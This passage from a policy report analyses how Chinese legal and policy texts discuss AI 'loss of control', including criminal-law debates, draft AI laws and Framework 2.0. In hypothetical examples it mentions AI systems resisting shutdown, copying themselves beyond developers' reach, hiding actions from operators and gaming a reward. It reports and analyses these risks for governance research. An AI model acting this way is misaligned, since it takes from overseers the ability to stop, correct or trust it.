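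The half of Li's definition about the inability to oversee and intervene is more useful for a text on severe risk. It is also closer to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose Chinese translation uses *shikong* for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A coder who used Li's full definition would find far more articles on loss of control in the same sample than one who used the *Report*'s.

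### Borrowing tests from state responsibility

Li also offers two tests from the law of state responsibility, the rules on when a state must answer for a wrongful act. As Li states them, a state has "overall control" of an armed group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. The stricter test, "effective control", requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question. Li suggests that both tests could apply by analogy, with an AI system in place of the armed group.

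Neither test depends on whether people can intervene, which is central to Li's own definition, so the results are odd. If a company's AI agent books travel for customers, the company would lack effective control because nobody orders each booking, even though an engineer could shut the agent down at once. Another company trained an agent, paid for its computers and planned its work, but the agent has since copied itself to machines that the company can't reach. That company could still appear to have overall control because of its training and planning, although it can no longer stop the agent.

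The tests also serve a different purpose, which is to decide whether a state is responsible for another group's actions. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States had effective control of operations in which the contra rebels broke international law. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but the court found too little evidence of such control. It held the United States responsible for its own unlawful acts but not for the contras' violations. If courts treated AI developers in the same way, a developer that lost control of its system would be liable for less of the damage, which is the opposite of what legislators would normally want.

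The analogy does capture the difference between directing a system in general and controlling a particular act. A person who supervises a thousand agents may set their tasks and budgets without being able to check any single action before it happens. Drafters could require control over particular acts for some uses, such as military ones, but would do better to avoid the phrase "effective control". International lawyers associate it with the court's test, which is somewhat wider than Li's summary because control over the specific operation can suffice without a direct order. A duty to remain able to "oversee, correct and stop" a system would be clearer.

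### Weapons knowledge out of control

Under the same heading, Li includes a passage from Framework 2.0 on *shikong* of the knowledge and capabilities behind nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. AI models' training data contains basic theory about such weapons. According to the passage, terrorists and extremists could use models to learn how to design, make and use these weapons if there is no effective management, which would make existing controls ineffective.

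The passage describes a loss of control over knowledge. The AI system may be doing what its user asks, which English writers would call misuse. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), treat the passage as describing misuse and distinguish it from loss of human control over AI. The Chinese translation of the *International AI Safety Report* places help with weapons under *eyi shiyong* (恶意使用), malicious use, and uses *shikong* only for systems that escape control.

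Chinese writers can use separate words for the two dangers. A 2026 Tsinghua CISS report on non-state actors uses *lanyong* (滥用), misuse, for terrorists' use of AI, including in the title of a chapter by Li. The coder should therefore check what has escaped control in each sentence. The article belongs under loss of control if it is an AI system, and under catastrophic misuse if it is weapons knowledge.

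Two delegations could both promise to prevent *shikong* ("loss of control") and mean different things, one thinking of terrorists using AI and the other of systems that resist shutdown. The first would want limits on who can use a model and what it will answer, but those limits would do little about a system that copied itself out of its developer's reach.

### "General" AI and the legal meaning of risk

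*Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in English normally means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. But *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", and some authors use the term for existing chatbots. The law article *The Data Risk and Legal Response Path of Artificial General Intelligence* dates the start of the AGI era to ChatGPT. It discusses unlawful data collection, insecure storage and use, and false output, and proposes better data law, ethical rules and administrative supervision. A keyword count would record it as an article on AGI, though its abstract is about data risks in today's chatbots.

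The usage also appears outside data law. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (苏若林, 贾开, 2025), writing on the analogy between AI and nuclear technology, describe large language models as the leading example of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The British government's translators tried to avoid the confusion by adding a syllable, *tongyongxing* (通用型), for "general-purpose", but their text still sometimes uses the shorter form. A count of the shorter term alone therefore overstates concern with human-level AI. The coder needs to see which systems the author gives as examples and what harm the author expects from them.

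"Risk" causes a similar problem in languages of the civil-law tradition, the code-based legal systems of continental Europe and Latin America. Spanish *riesgo* and Portuguese *risco* can mean either the possibility of harm or a ground for strict liability (liability without fault). Brazil's Civil Code imposes such liability when someone's normal activity is inherently risky for others. An article on the *risco* of AI may therefore cover who pays after an accident but not how likely or severe the accident is. Spanish *responsabilidad objetiva* and Portuguese *responsabilidade objetiva* are good signs of the liability meaning.

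### Search terms and their tests

The terms below are a starting list. A dagger marks terms that appear in the texts discussed above. The others are ordinary translations that a researcher still has to test.

| Language | Loss of control | Misuse | Safety and security | Known problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 失控†, 脱离人类控制† | 滥用†, 恶意使用† | 安全†, 安保† | 失控 also finds weapons knowledge |
| Spanish | pérdida de control, fuera de control | uso indebido†, uso malicioso | seguridad†, seguro† | *Seguro* also means insurance |
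| Portuguese | perda de controle (Brazil), perda de controlo (Portugal) | uso indevido, uso malicioso | segurança, seguro | *Seguro* also means insurance |
| Indonesian | kehilangan kendali, lepas kendali | penyalahgunaan | keselamatan, keamanan, aman | AI is both *kecerdasan buatan* and *kecerdasan artifisial* |
| Arabic | فقدان السيطرة, الخروج عن السيطرة | إساءة الاستخدام | السلامة, الأمن, مأمونة†, مؤمنة† | Without vowel marks, مؤمنة can also mean "believing" |

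Searches using the Chinese terms for loss of control and misuse miss the abstract of one known article. Weng Chunlu (翁春露, 2025) discusses preventing a Chernobyl-style AI accident and considers worst cases and safety thresholds, but the abstract and keywords use *anquan fengxian* (安全风险, safety or security risk) and never *shikong* (loss of control). A search for 安全 would find the abstract, but among a huge number of other results. Adding 最坏情形 ("worst case") to the loss-of-control terms would be a more precise way to find it.

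To test a list of search terms, a researcher can take ten relevant articles found another way, such as through colleagues' suggestions, and see how many the terms retrieve. The researcher can then read 20 random results and count how many are off the subject. Arabic needs a further check because software can extract the wrong letters from a PDF. In text extracted from the Arabic resolution, the word for "artificial" in the title is misspelled, so an exact search for "artificial intelligence" fails there.

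### Back-translation

In back-translation, one person translates a text and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates the result back. Comparing the back-translation with the original exposes changes in meaning. This method would catch two such changes in the glossary's own English. One is in the passage on weapons knowledge, where the Chinese for "if it cannot be effectively managed" is translated as "Without insufficient management", which means the reverse.

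Framework 2.0 warns of *shikong fengxian* (失控风险), or risks from loss of control, that could threaten human survival. The glossary translates this as "uncontrolled risks", while China Daily uses "runaway risks" in its report of a Chinese professor's comments on the same principle. Someone translating "uncontrolled risks" back into Chinese could choose a phrase for risks that nobody has yet dealt with, which might include ordinary fraud. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the framework came with an English translation. Many English readers will read only that translation and may never notice the difference.

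Back-translation can miss errors. "Safety" becomes *anquan* and then "safety" again, so the back-translation looks correct even if Chinese readers understood "security". An experienced back-translator may also guess what the author meant and correct a mistake without noticing it. It helps to ask for every plausible English meaning of a disputed term instead of just the best one.

Another method is for each side to write its own definitions. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua CISS have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and their experts decided to build parallel glossaries. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Negotiators could also test a draft clause on particular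 cases, such as an agent that ignores a shutdown command, a terrorist who gets weapons advice from a chatbot, and a thief who steals a model. If the delegations disagree about which cases the clause covers, they need to change its wording, even if every translation looks correct.

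## Reading Chinese: the dispute over strong AI in criminal law, 2017 to 2022

Chinese lawyers wrote about AI escaping human control, sometimes using the word *shikong* (失控), well before the release of ChatGPT. In much of this discussion, criminal law scholars argued over whether a future robot could commit a crime, and addressed the danger it might pose only as a secondary matter. Some joined the debate only to dismiss the idea. A researcher who searches only for catastrophic risk could miss this debate.

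### The 2017 plan and the wave of articles

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which made AI a national strategy. The plan was mainly about technology and industry, but the State Council also called for laws, ethical norms and the ability to assess the *anquan* (safety or security) of AI.

In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in legal research on AI"), Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019), a law professor at Southeast University, describes explosive growth in criminal-law publications on AI from 2017 and suggests that the plan's policy signal may have caused it. In a paper for a Chinese-Japanese symposium, *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* ("Criminal risks from intelligent agents and the attribution of responsibility"), Liu Renwen (刘仁文) also connects the growth with the plan. Neither gives a count, and the articles discussed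 below are selected examples, not a random sample.

### Liu Xianquan's case for robot offenders

Liu Xianquan (刘宪权) of East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai is the scholar most associated with the idea of robot offenders. In a 2018 article, he and Hu Hejia argued that a robot should bear criminal responsibility if it develops its own consciousness and will through deep learning and then commits a seriously harmful act outside its programming. Ye Liangfang (叶良芳, 2019) quotes this central claim in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a qualified subject of criminal responsibility?"). The phrase *设计和编制的程序范围* ("the scope of the designed and written program") is a useful search term for this debate because opponents of the idea repeat it.

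Liu Xianquan (2019) gave the argument at length in the law journal *Faxue*, and a Japanese journal later published a translation, *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in criminal responsibility in the age of AI"). He divides robots into three generations. Ordinary robots, such as cash machines, can't learn. "Weak" intelligent robots, the kind that exists today, learn from data but remain human tools. "Strong" ones would decide and act with their own consciousness and will. He estimates that the "human" element makes up 10 to 30 percent of a cash machine, perhaps 50 to 70 percent of a weak robot and over 90 percent of a strong one, but doesn't explain how this could be measured. He argues that as a machine becomes better able to judge and control its own conduct, people control it less, and criminal responsibility should shift accordingly.

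Liu Xianquan holds people responsible for what today's robots do. Developers who build a robot for crime commit an intentional offence, and those who carelessly leave a flaw in a robot may be guilty of negligence. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it is an accident and nobody should go to prison. But he thinks it would be wrong to punish only the designer or user of a strong robot, because it would no longer be their tool.

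One objection was that no punishment in China's criminal code fits a robot, which has no life, liberty or property to lose. Liu Xianquan replies with the history of companies. The 1979 code didn't recognise organisations as offenders, partly because its main penalties couldn't apply to them, but the 1997 code did. Legislators can therefore decide what counts as a crime and then create a penalty to match. He proposes three for robots without a body:

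- deleting the data that the robot needed for the offence, which he compares to cutting off a murderer's hands;
- rewriting its program so that it can act only under human control;
- deleting the program altogether, as the equivalent of a death sentence.

The state could confine robots with bodies and re-educate them by entering ethical and legal rules, or scrap those that it couldn't reform. He adds that a strong robot would resemble a person more than a company does, because a company can't exist without its members. He also cites two foreign precedents, a 2016 proposal in the European Parliament for "electronic persons" and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia, while admitting that neither involved strong AI. (Arabic and Indonesian lawyers have discussed robot personality too.)

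Liu Xianquan argues that lawyers should prepare for strong robots even though they don't exist. He notes that the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could destroy humanity, while Robin Li, the head of the technology company Baidu, said it could not threaten human safety. Liu trusts Hawking more because business leaders want to avoid regulation. He also thinks it is safer to believe in the danger. If strong robots never appear, the believers will only have worried for nothing, but if the robots appear after everyone has dismissed the possibility, people may be unable to regulate them and may even come under their control.

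This is a reason to prepare for dangerous machines, but not to make them criminally liable. All the penalties he proposes require that someone can still reach the robot and change or destroy it. If people have lost that ability, they can't carry out the sentence, and if they still have it, they can disable the robot without a trial.

### Ye Liangfang's denial of awareness, will and feeling

Most opponents had replied that current AI can't be an offender, which left open whether future AI could. Ye, a law professor at Zhejiang University, thought this conceded too much and argued that strong AI with a human kind of mind is impossible.

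The first part of the argument is about cognition. Ye argues that AI succeeds only in single fields, and that AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, relied on huge amounts of data and fast search. Machines also lack the common sense that people acquire in childhood. A three-year-old knows that picking up a toy block changes its position but not its colour, but programmers would have to tell a machine everything that stays the same. General-purpose models have since made the claim about single fields outdated.

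Ye's argument about will is harder to test. Ye maintains that engineers can't put consciousness into a machine and that it can't arise there by itself, because human consciousness develops as a person grows up. A driverless car, for example, doesn't move until somebody starts it. Ye also accuses optimists of contradicting themselves when they say that a machine will act autonomously but that people can always cut its power. Ye reasons that a machine has no free will if people can switch it off. But a guard's power to lock up a prisoner doesn't mean that the prisoner has no will.

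The last requirement is the ability to feel pleasure and pain. Ye draws on Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Feuerbach, who held that punishment deters people because they expect it to hurt more than the crime would please them. A robot would feel neither, so the threat of deletion couldn't frighten it. Supporters of robot offenders pointed out that European courts once tried animals, with more than 200 recorded cases between the ninth and nineteenth centuries, including a trial of rats at Autun in 1522. Ye answers that the animals couldn't connect the trial with what they had done, and that Europeans were right to stop trying them.

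Ye has a better reply on companies. A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, who can respond by supervising it more closely, and people make the decisions that lead to its crimes. Liu Xianquan's strong robot would have no such people behind it. Liu could answer that it wouldn't need them because it would have a will of its own, so the dispute again depends on whether such a will is possible.

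Ye calls the fear that AI will control or destroy humanity needless, but takes warnings about technical risks seriously because robots can become unpredictable even to their designers. Ye wants the law to divide duties of care among those who design, make, sell and use driverless cars. Ye also thinks some AI research should be forbidden, as human cloning is.

### Liu Yanhong's "false problem"

Liu Yanhong spends less time on whether strong AI is possible. She complains that lawyers were inventing problems and giving old ones a fashionable label. China had its first cash machine in 1987, yet scholars were presenting thefts from them as AI crime. They also treated the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015 as a killing by an intelligent robot, although the machine was ordinary automatic equipment. She writes that the robot Sophia's citizenship was a publicity stunt.

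Liu Yanhong then turns to the proposed punishments, which are deleting data, changing programs and scrapping devices. Service centres do these things every day and judge them by whether the repair works. She argues that punishment is different because it condemns offenders and makes them suffer. A robot can't suffer, and in this respect she ranks it below an ant. The state could get the same results through technical rules for developers and users, without calling the machine a criminal.

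Liu Yanhong asks why a strong AI that was cleverer than people and had a will of its own would accept a scheme designed by today's lawyers. By then, she suggests, the machines might be considering what laws to make for humans. In response to the view that it is safer to believe in the danger, she asks whether lawyers should also write rules for aliens and Iron Man.

The comparison with aliens is weak because companies are trying to build more capable AI. The argument about intelligence holds only for rules that the machine itself would have to obey. A law that requires a company to get a licence before training a system doesn't depend on the system's consent. If a very intelligent system would ignore human rules, that is a reason to restrict who may build one.

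Liu Xianquan and Liu Yanhong both acknowledge grants from the National Social Science Fund, China's main public fund for such research, so funding doesn't obviously explain the disagreement.

### Whether the danger depends on legal personality

Several of these arguments, including those about pain, repair, animals and companies, concern only legal personality. They could all be correct even if a machine killed thousands of people, since a machine can cause harm without feeling anything. Refuting the case for treating robots as offenders therefore doesn't show that robots are safe.

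Ye's arguments about cognition and will also bear on how dangerous AI is, but to different degrees. A system that is competent at only one task has fewer ways to escape control, so limits on its abilities would be reassuring. A lack of consciousness would be much less reassuring, since training that rewards a program for finishing tasks could be enough to make it resist shutdown.

Liu Renwen draws a similar distinction in a direct reply to Liu Yanhong. He calls the danger a "true problem" and cites fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, but he rejects the idea that robots can be offenders. He asks why, if rewriting a program would stop a robot from offending again, the designers didn't write it that way in the first place. He also doubts that people could destroy a robot that had escaped their control and set out to eliminate them.

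Instead of punishment, Liu Renwen proposes security measures, which in criminal law allow the state to remove a danger without blaming anyone. If there were evidence that a system had seriously harmed people and would continue to, the judicial authorities could consult technical experts and then order measures to make it safe. This avoids punishing something that can't be guilty. But the authorities would act only after serious harm, and they would still need access to the system. The car crashes he cites are also evidence of faulty software, not of machines that nobody could stop.

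### Two warnings from 2018

Other lawyers had warned of the danger and opposed legal personality for AI before Liu Renwen did. Zhang Min and Li Qian (张敏, 李倩, 2018), of Northwestern Polytechnical University, give the risk of *shikong* (loss of control) its own heading in *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控* ("Safety risks of AI applications and their legal prevention and control"). If AI surpassed human intelligence and escaped human control, they write, it might push humanity aside or destroy it. They still insist that AI is a tool that should have no legal personality.

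Zhang and Li would let companies use most AI freely. Systems with emotions or self-awareness would need official approval, which the government might grant for purposes such as keeping lonely people company. They would ban autonomous weapons and allow technology that might destroy humanity only in research. Their evidence for the timing is poor, since it is largely predictions by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and a blog post about an artificial brain. The exception for research is also a serious gap, because a system could escape during a laboratory test.

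*人工智能发展的潜在风险及法律防控监管* ("Potential risks of AI development and their legal prevention and supervision"), a 2018 article in a journal of Beijing University of Technology, raises the possibility of irreversible harm to society and even to human civilisation. It proposes a system of prevention beforehand, control during development and supervision afterwards. If the harm is irreversible, the system has to rely mainly on prevention. The abstract doesn't specify how the harm would come about, so anyone coding the article from the abstract alone should record a severe risk but not loss of control.

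The table compares the five positions on robots and danger.

| Scholar | Could AI be an offender or legal person? | Danger of AI beyond human control | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Xianquan | Yes, if strong AI arrives | Serious | Penalties for strong robots; duties for developers now |
| Ye | Never | Unfounded, though technical risks are real | Duties of care for designers, makers and users |
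| Liu Yanhong | No | Speculation | Existing law; technical rules for people |
| Liu Renwen | No | Serious | Technical measures against the dangerous system |
| Zhang and Li | No | Serious | Licences and bans |

A "no" in the second column does not imply indifference to loss of control. Liu Renwen has a "no" there, as do Zhang and Li, and all three are concerned about it.

### Strong AI without consciousness

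The most developed of these accounts of danger came from outside the law faculties. Wang Yanyu (王彦雨, 2020), a researcher on the history and strategy of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for a separate field of AI risk research in *人工智能风险研究：一个亟待开拓的研究场域* ("AI risk research: a field in urgent need of development"). He thought mixing risk with ethics had made people take risk less seriously.

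Wang distinguishes two meanings of strong AI. One is a machine that becomes conscious and tries to control humanity, which he considers more a philosophical idea than a scientific one. The other is a machine that can change its goals or form new ones, and then act on them. He thinks this could happen without consciousness, for example through systems that learn from one another or repeatedly improve their own code. Ye's argument about consciousness doesn't apply to this second kind of machine.

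Wang's examples of loss of control are less convincing. He says it occurs when a system that can learn departs from its original goals under inadequate supervision. In one case, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing. That illustrates a mistaken goal, but the researchers could stop the game. He also includes the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Ethiopia in 2019 after software misread a sensor and overrode the pilots. The pilots did lose control, but the software followed fixed rules and did not learn, so the crash doesn't fit his description.

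Wang is more persuasive on why voluntary ethics may fail. By his count, more than 70 sets of AI ethics rules already existed, most without clear limits or penalties. In July 2018 about 2,400 researchers and developers signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, but two months later, at UN talks in Geneva, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons. Wang wants red lines for research, with powers to warn, punish and stop those who cross them. He would accept an agreement among a few companies if it changed what they did.

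Wang also points to an older Chinese literature. In 1999 the scholar Liu Yidong introduced the idea of *zhihui zhishi* (致毁知识), knowledge that leads to destruction. By 2002 Liu was writing about the *shikong* of scientific and technical knowledge, more than two decades before the 2025 safety framework used the word in connection with weapons.

Engineers took up the subject in 2021, when Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues, among them the computer scientists Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, published *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"). The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work. The English title translates *qiang rengong zhineng* (强人工智能), literally "strong AI", as artificial general intelligence. Liu and colleagues trace the danger to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and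 an autonomous consciousness that people can't control.

Liu Yuqing and colleagues would assess such a system by examining its abilities, motives and behaviour. They argue that developers should make models explainable and strictly limit the models' basic values during research, then select the system's motives and give it human values when it is in use. These proposals set goals for engineers without showing that anyone could achieve them, but they don't depend on whether a court could convict a machine.

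### Criminal law after the dispute

Some criminal lawyers had meanwhile grown impatient with the focus on robots. Yu Chong (于冲) criticized "science-fiction criminal law" in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("Approaches to AI in criminal law from the perspective of criminal compliance") and wanted to assess what developers do. Under this approach, companies would have to check their data and algorithms for risks in advance.

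The older argument continued after ChatGPT's release. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (2024), an article on generative AI and criminal responsibility, classes ChatGPT as weak AI but maintains that such systems might develop free will and qualify as offenders. Zhou Guangquan (周光权, 2026) of Tsinghua University returns to human negligence in *人工智能时代的过失犯论* ("Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence"). He mainly asks whether designers and manufacturers could control the risk and had planned reasonable measures against it. He does not require them to have foreseen the particular accident, only a low level of danger that is hard to specify. By the time he wrote, proposals for a general AI law had brought the subject of loss of control back into Chinese legal writing.

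## Reading Chinese: proposals for an AI law and severe risk since 2023

Two groups of Chinese scholars published complete drafts of an AI law, one in August 2023 and one in March 2024. Both include duties of human supervision. An official framework from September 2025 goes further and discusses knowledge about weapons and AI that escapes human control, and a few scholars have written about AI disasters at length. But most of the drafts, articles and interviews discussed below give far more space to data, content, liability and the growth of the industry than to severe risk.

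### Finding the articles

CNKI (中国知网, China National Knowledge Infrastructure) is the main database of Chinese journals. Anyone can search its titles, abstracts and keywords, but most full texts require a subscription. Since 2023, CNKI has also restricted foreign access to some collections, such as dissertations. A researcher can limit the results to journals in the CSSCI, a citation index from Nanjing University that many Chinese universities use as a list of leading journals. The China Law Society keeps a narrower index for law, the CLSCI.

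CNKI can chart the topics of any set of search results, which gives a quick count, but the count depends on how the search is set up. A search of abstracts for *shikong* (失控, loss of control) misses Weng Chunlu's article on an AI "Chernobyl", which a full-text search would find. A search limited to law journals would also miss it, because it appeared in *China Soft Science* (中国软科学), a policy journal.

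Some journals also publish abstracts on their own websites. *The Jurist* (法学家), a law journal of Renmin University, has the abstract of Zhou Guangquan's 2026 article on negligence in Chinese and English. The English version begins with the statement that "unpredictable risks have increased greatly", which has no counterpart in the Chinese. A coder who read only the English might record a greater concern about risk than Zhou expressed.

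Work from outside mainland China may use different characters or terms. *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), a Hong Kong journal, uses traditional characters, in which "risk" is 風險 instead of 风险. Writers in Taiwan usually call AI 人工智慧, not 人工智能.

Weng's survey of earlier research suggests that little Chinese legal work on loss of control was available to cite. On this subject, Weng cites two foreign works, one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and one by the AI researcher Dario Amodei and colleagues, and one Chinese article. The Chinese article, by Liu Yanhong, who in 2019 had dismissed the idea of robot offenders, is about ideological infiltration and threats to digital sovereignty from foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT. Weng's citations are one author's selection and don't measure how much had been published. The works discussed below are also selected examples, so they show what positions Chinese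 scholars take but not how common each position is.

### Two drafts of an AI law

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. A research group of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, then published a model law, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The group has since revised it, so a treaty drafter should check the latest version before citing an article.

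The second draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is a proposal by scholars, like the model law, despite its official-sounding title. Its seven drafters came from six universities and a research academy under China's industry ministry.

Under the model law, a national AI office would draw up a "Negative List" of products and services that nobody could develop or offer without a permit. Applicants would need specialists in human supervision, technical measures to keep the AI safe and controllable, and an emergency plan. After a preliminary check, the office would normally have 45 days to decide. A developer would have to apply again if an improvement or a new use changed the risk, and could lose the permit after repeated security incidents. Providers of anything not on the list would only have to file information about it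 with the authorities.

The draft doesn't specify what belongs on the list. The office would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and what harm could result if someone "attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and utilized" it. China's Data Security Law of 2021 uses very similar wording to classify data. The test works well for a stolen model, but poorly for one that resists shutdown when no one has attacked or stolen it.

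Zhang and colleagues would require a licence only where another law or regulation already does. They rely instead on a category called "critical AI", which covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models on which others build products) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The draft does not specify that level, whereas the EU's AI Act gives a figure for training compute.

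| | Model law, 2023 | Scholars' draft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in advance | For everything on the Negative List | Only where other rules require it |
| Foundation models | Risk management, a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, an annual report | For the largest: a security unit, a yearly risk assessment, an emergency plan |
| Human control | People must be able to intervene or take over listed services at any time | Human supervision and audit; users must be able to supervise critical AI |
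| Liability for damage | Developers and providers must prove they were not at fault | The same rule for providers of critical AI; ordinary fault for other AI |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4 percent of annual revenue | 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover |

The model law has the stronger rule on human control. One of its general principles is that people can "continuously supervise and control AI", and an inspector could test compliance with its specific duty to allow a takeover at any time. But that duty binds only providers, meaning those who offer AI commercially or to the public. A company that built a listed model and used it only in its own laboratory would need a permit and a safety evaluation, but the takeover duty wouldn't apply.

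One article of the 2024 draft allows developers and providers of critical AI to interrupt its operation in an emergency, but doesn't require them to. If they do, they must resume it promptly once the danger is over. The draft exempts scientific research and free, open-source AI from the whole law. The research exemption could cover the stage at which a dangerous ability first appears, although it isn't clear whether a company's work on a commercial model would count as research. The open-source exemption is a larger gap, because anyone can copy an open model and remove its safeguards.

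Zhang and colleagues nevertheless included an article on *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), a term that can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. Developers of such AI would have to use value alignment (making a system act in accordance with human values), regularly assess the AI's safety and report the results. The draft defines the term as AI with broad cognitive abilities that is useful in several fields, so the article could cover the models behind existing chatbots. It sets no standard for passing the assessment and no procedure for the authorities to follow when a system fails. The article comes at the end of a chapter on special uses, after articles on medical AI, self-driving cars and credit scoring.

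The drafts also differ in how much they promote AI. Eighteen of the 96 articles in the 2024 draft form a chapter on development, with measures such as shared computing power, public data and tax credits. The model law has eight articles in its equivalent chapter and ten on its permit system.

### No national AI law yet

China had no national law specifically on AI as of 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to accelerate basic, comprehensive AI legislation"). The day before, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law. The official also promised more legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for the whole life of a system. In October, the Communist Party's cybersecurity commission listed AI among the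 subjects for basic legislation in its five-year plan, according to the Beijing News's *《国家信息化"十五五"规划》印发* (2026).

The legislature's timetable is less urgent. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review. The "healthy development" of AI appears only in a third group, made up of preparatory projects, alongside online violence. The responsible bodies are to research and draft these projects quickly, but the plan sets no date for review, which is to take place "as circumstances allow".

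Some scholars see good reasons to delay a general AI law. In the Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview with two legal experts, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that China should first solve particular problems through narrow rules, and write a general law once legislators understand how AI develops and how industries use it. China already has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law has added provisions on AI. A delegation can find what Chinese companies must do today in these rules, not in the scholars' drafts.

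### Weapons and loss of control in Framework 2.0

Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. One of the two, TC260, writes technical standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as the joint work of government-linked technical institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

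The framework pairs nearly 30 risks with measures against them. It recommends excluding sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data, to keep this knowledge from extremists. This would help only in part, because a model that looks up documents while answering could still find the excluded material. The framework itself warns about this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation.

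An appendix recommends a human control system at critical stages to guard against loss of control, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". It also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These devices could stop a system that still runs on its operator's computers, but they would do little about one that had copied itself elsewhere, even though the framework's account of loss of control includes AI that copies itself.

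The framework also warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. Sheehan and Singer find its response unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of how flaws spread from open-source models. Still, the framework recognizes a danger from these models, which the 2024 draft law would have exempted.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the framework's treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes from its first version. In an explanatory article that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong gives AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable behaviour as examples of existential risks that the framework has brought into policy. This is one expert's reading, but it shows that a Chinese legal scholar could read the framework as addressing catastrophe as well as harmful content.

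The recommendations could become binding through technical standards. TC260 published a draft plan for them four months after the first version of the framework, and some, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. Labelling is a much easier subject than loss of control, however, so later standards may not come as quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, and they expect that to continue.

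### Weng's plan for an AI "Chernobyl"

Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, makes the most detailed case for preparing for disaster. The article lists a grant for research on national security law. Weng thinks risk management usually begins when a danger is already developing and ends when the damage is done, so it pays too little attention to who created the danger and to what later generations will suffer.

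Weng argues that AI needs a different approach because people and machines reach conclusions so differently that neither can fully follow the other, and because automated decisions can be irreversible. A self-driving car may identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, which leaves nobody time to correct a faulty sensor. Trading programs can crash a market almost as fast. Weng extends the argument from these ordinary accidents to AI that escapes human control and brings about a collapse of values, science and social order. Weng wants planners to treat this worst case as certain to happen, however improbable it seems.

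The first proposal is a moving safety threshold, the point beyond which people could no longer control a particular system. Because a fixed limit would soon be too strict or too lax, developers would adjust the threshold using data from inside the system, its surroundings and past incidents. They would have to justify each change to outside reviewers and show users the current safety level. But developers under commercial pressure could raise the threshold step by step, with a plausible reason each time.

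For the worst case, Weng proposes several further measures:

- a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like the relay that trips an electrical circuit;
- a list that ranks systems by ability, with monthly audits for models that can write code on their own;
- a deposit from makers of robots, in proportion to the most damage the robot could do;
- lifelong responsibility of the development team for extreme risks;
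- a worldwide freeze on certain functions of similar systems when any region detects an extreme risk, until all of them have passed a safety assessment.

The freeze is the proposal most relevant to a treaty and the least developed. If a laboratory in Germany discovered that a coding model was hiding its actions from its operators, Weng's plan would let someone suspend the coding functions of similar models everywhere. Weng doesn't specify who would give the order, which models count as similar, or how the freeze would be applied to copies on private computers. The list has also aged quickly, because writing code is now a normal ability of general-purpose models, so monthly audits would cover nearly all of them.

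Some of the smaller ideas are easier to apply. For example, a city whose newest AI manages its water and electricity would keep a simple offline version to maintain basic services if the main one became dangerous. This would limit the damage even if nobody understood what had gone wrong.

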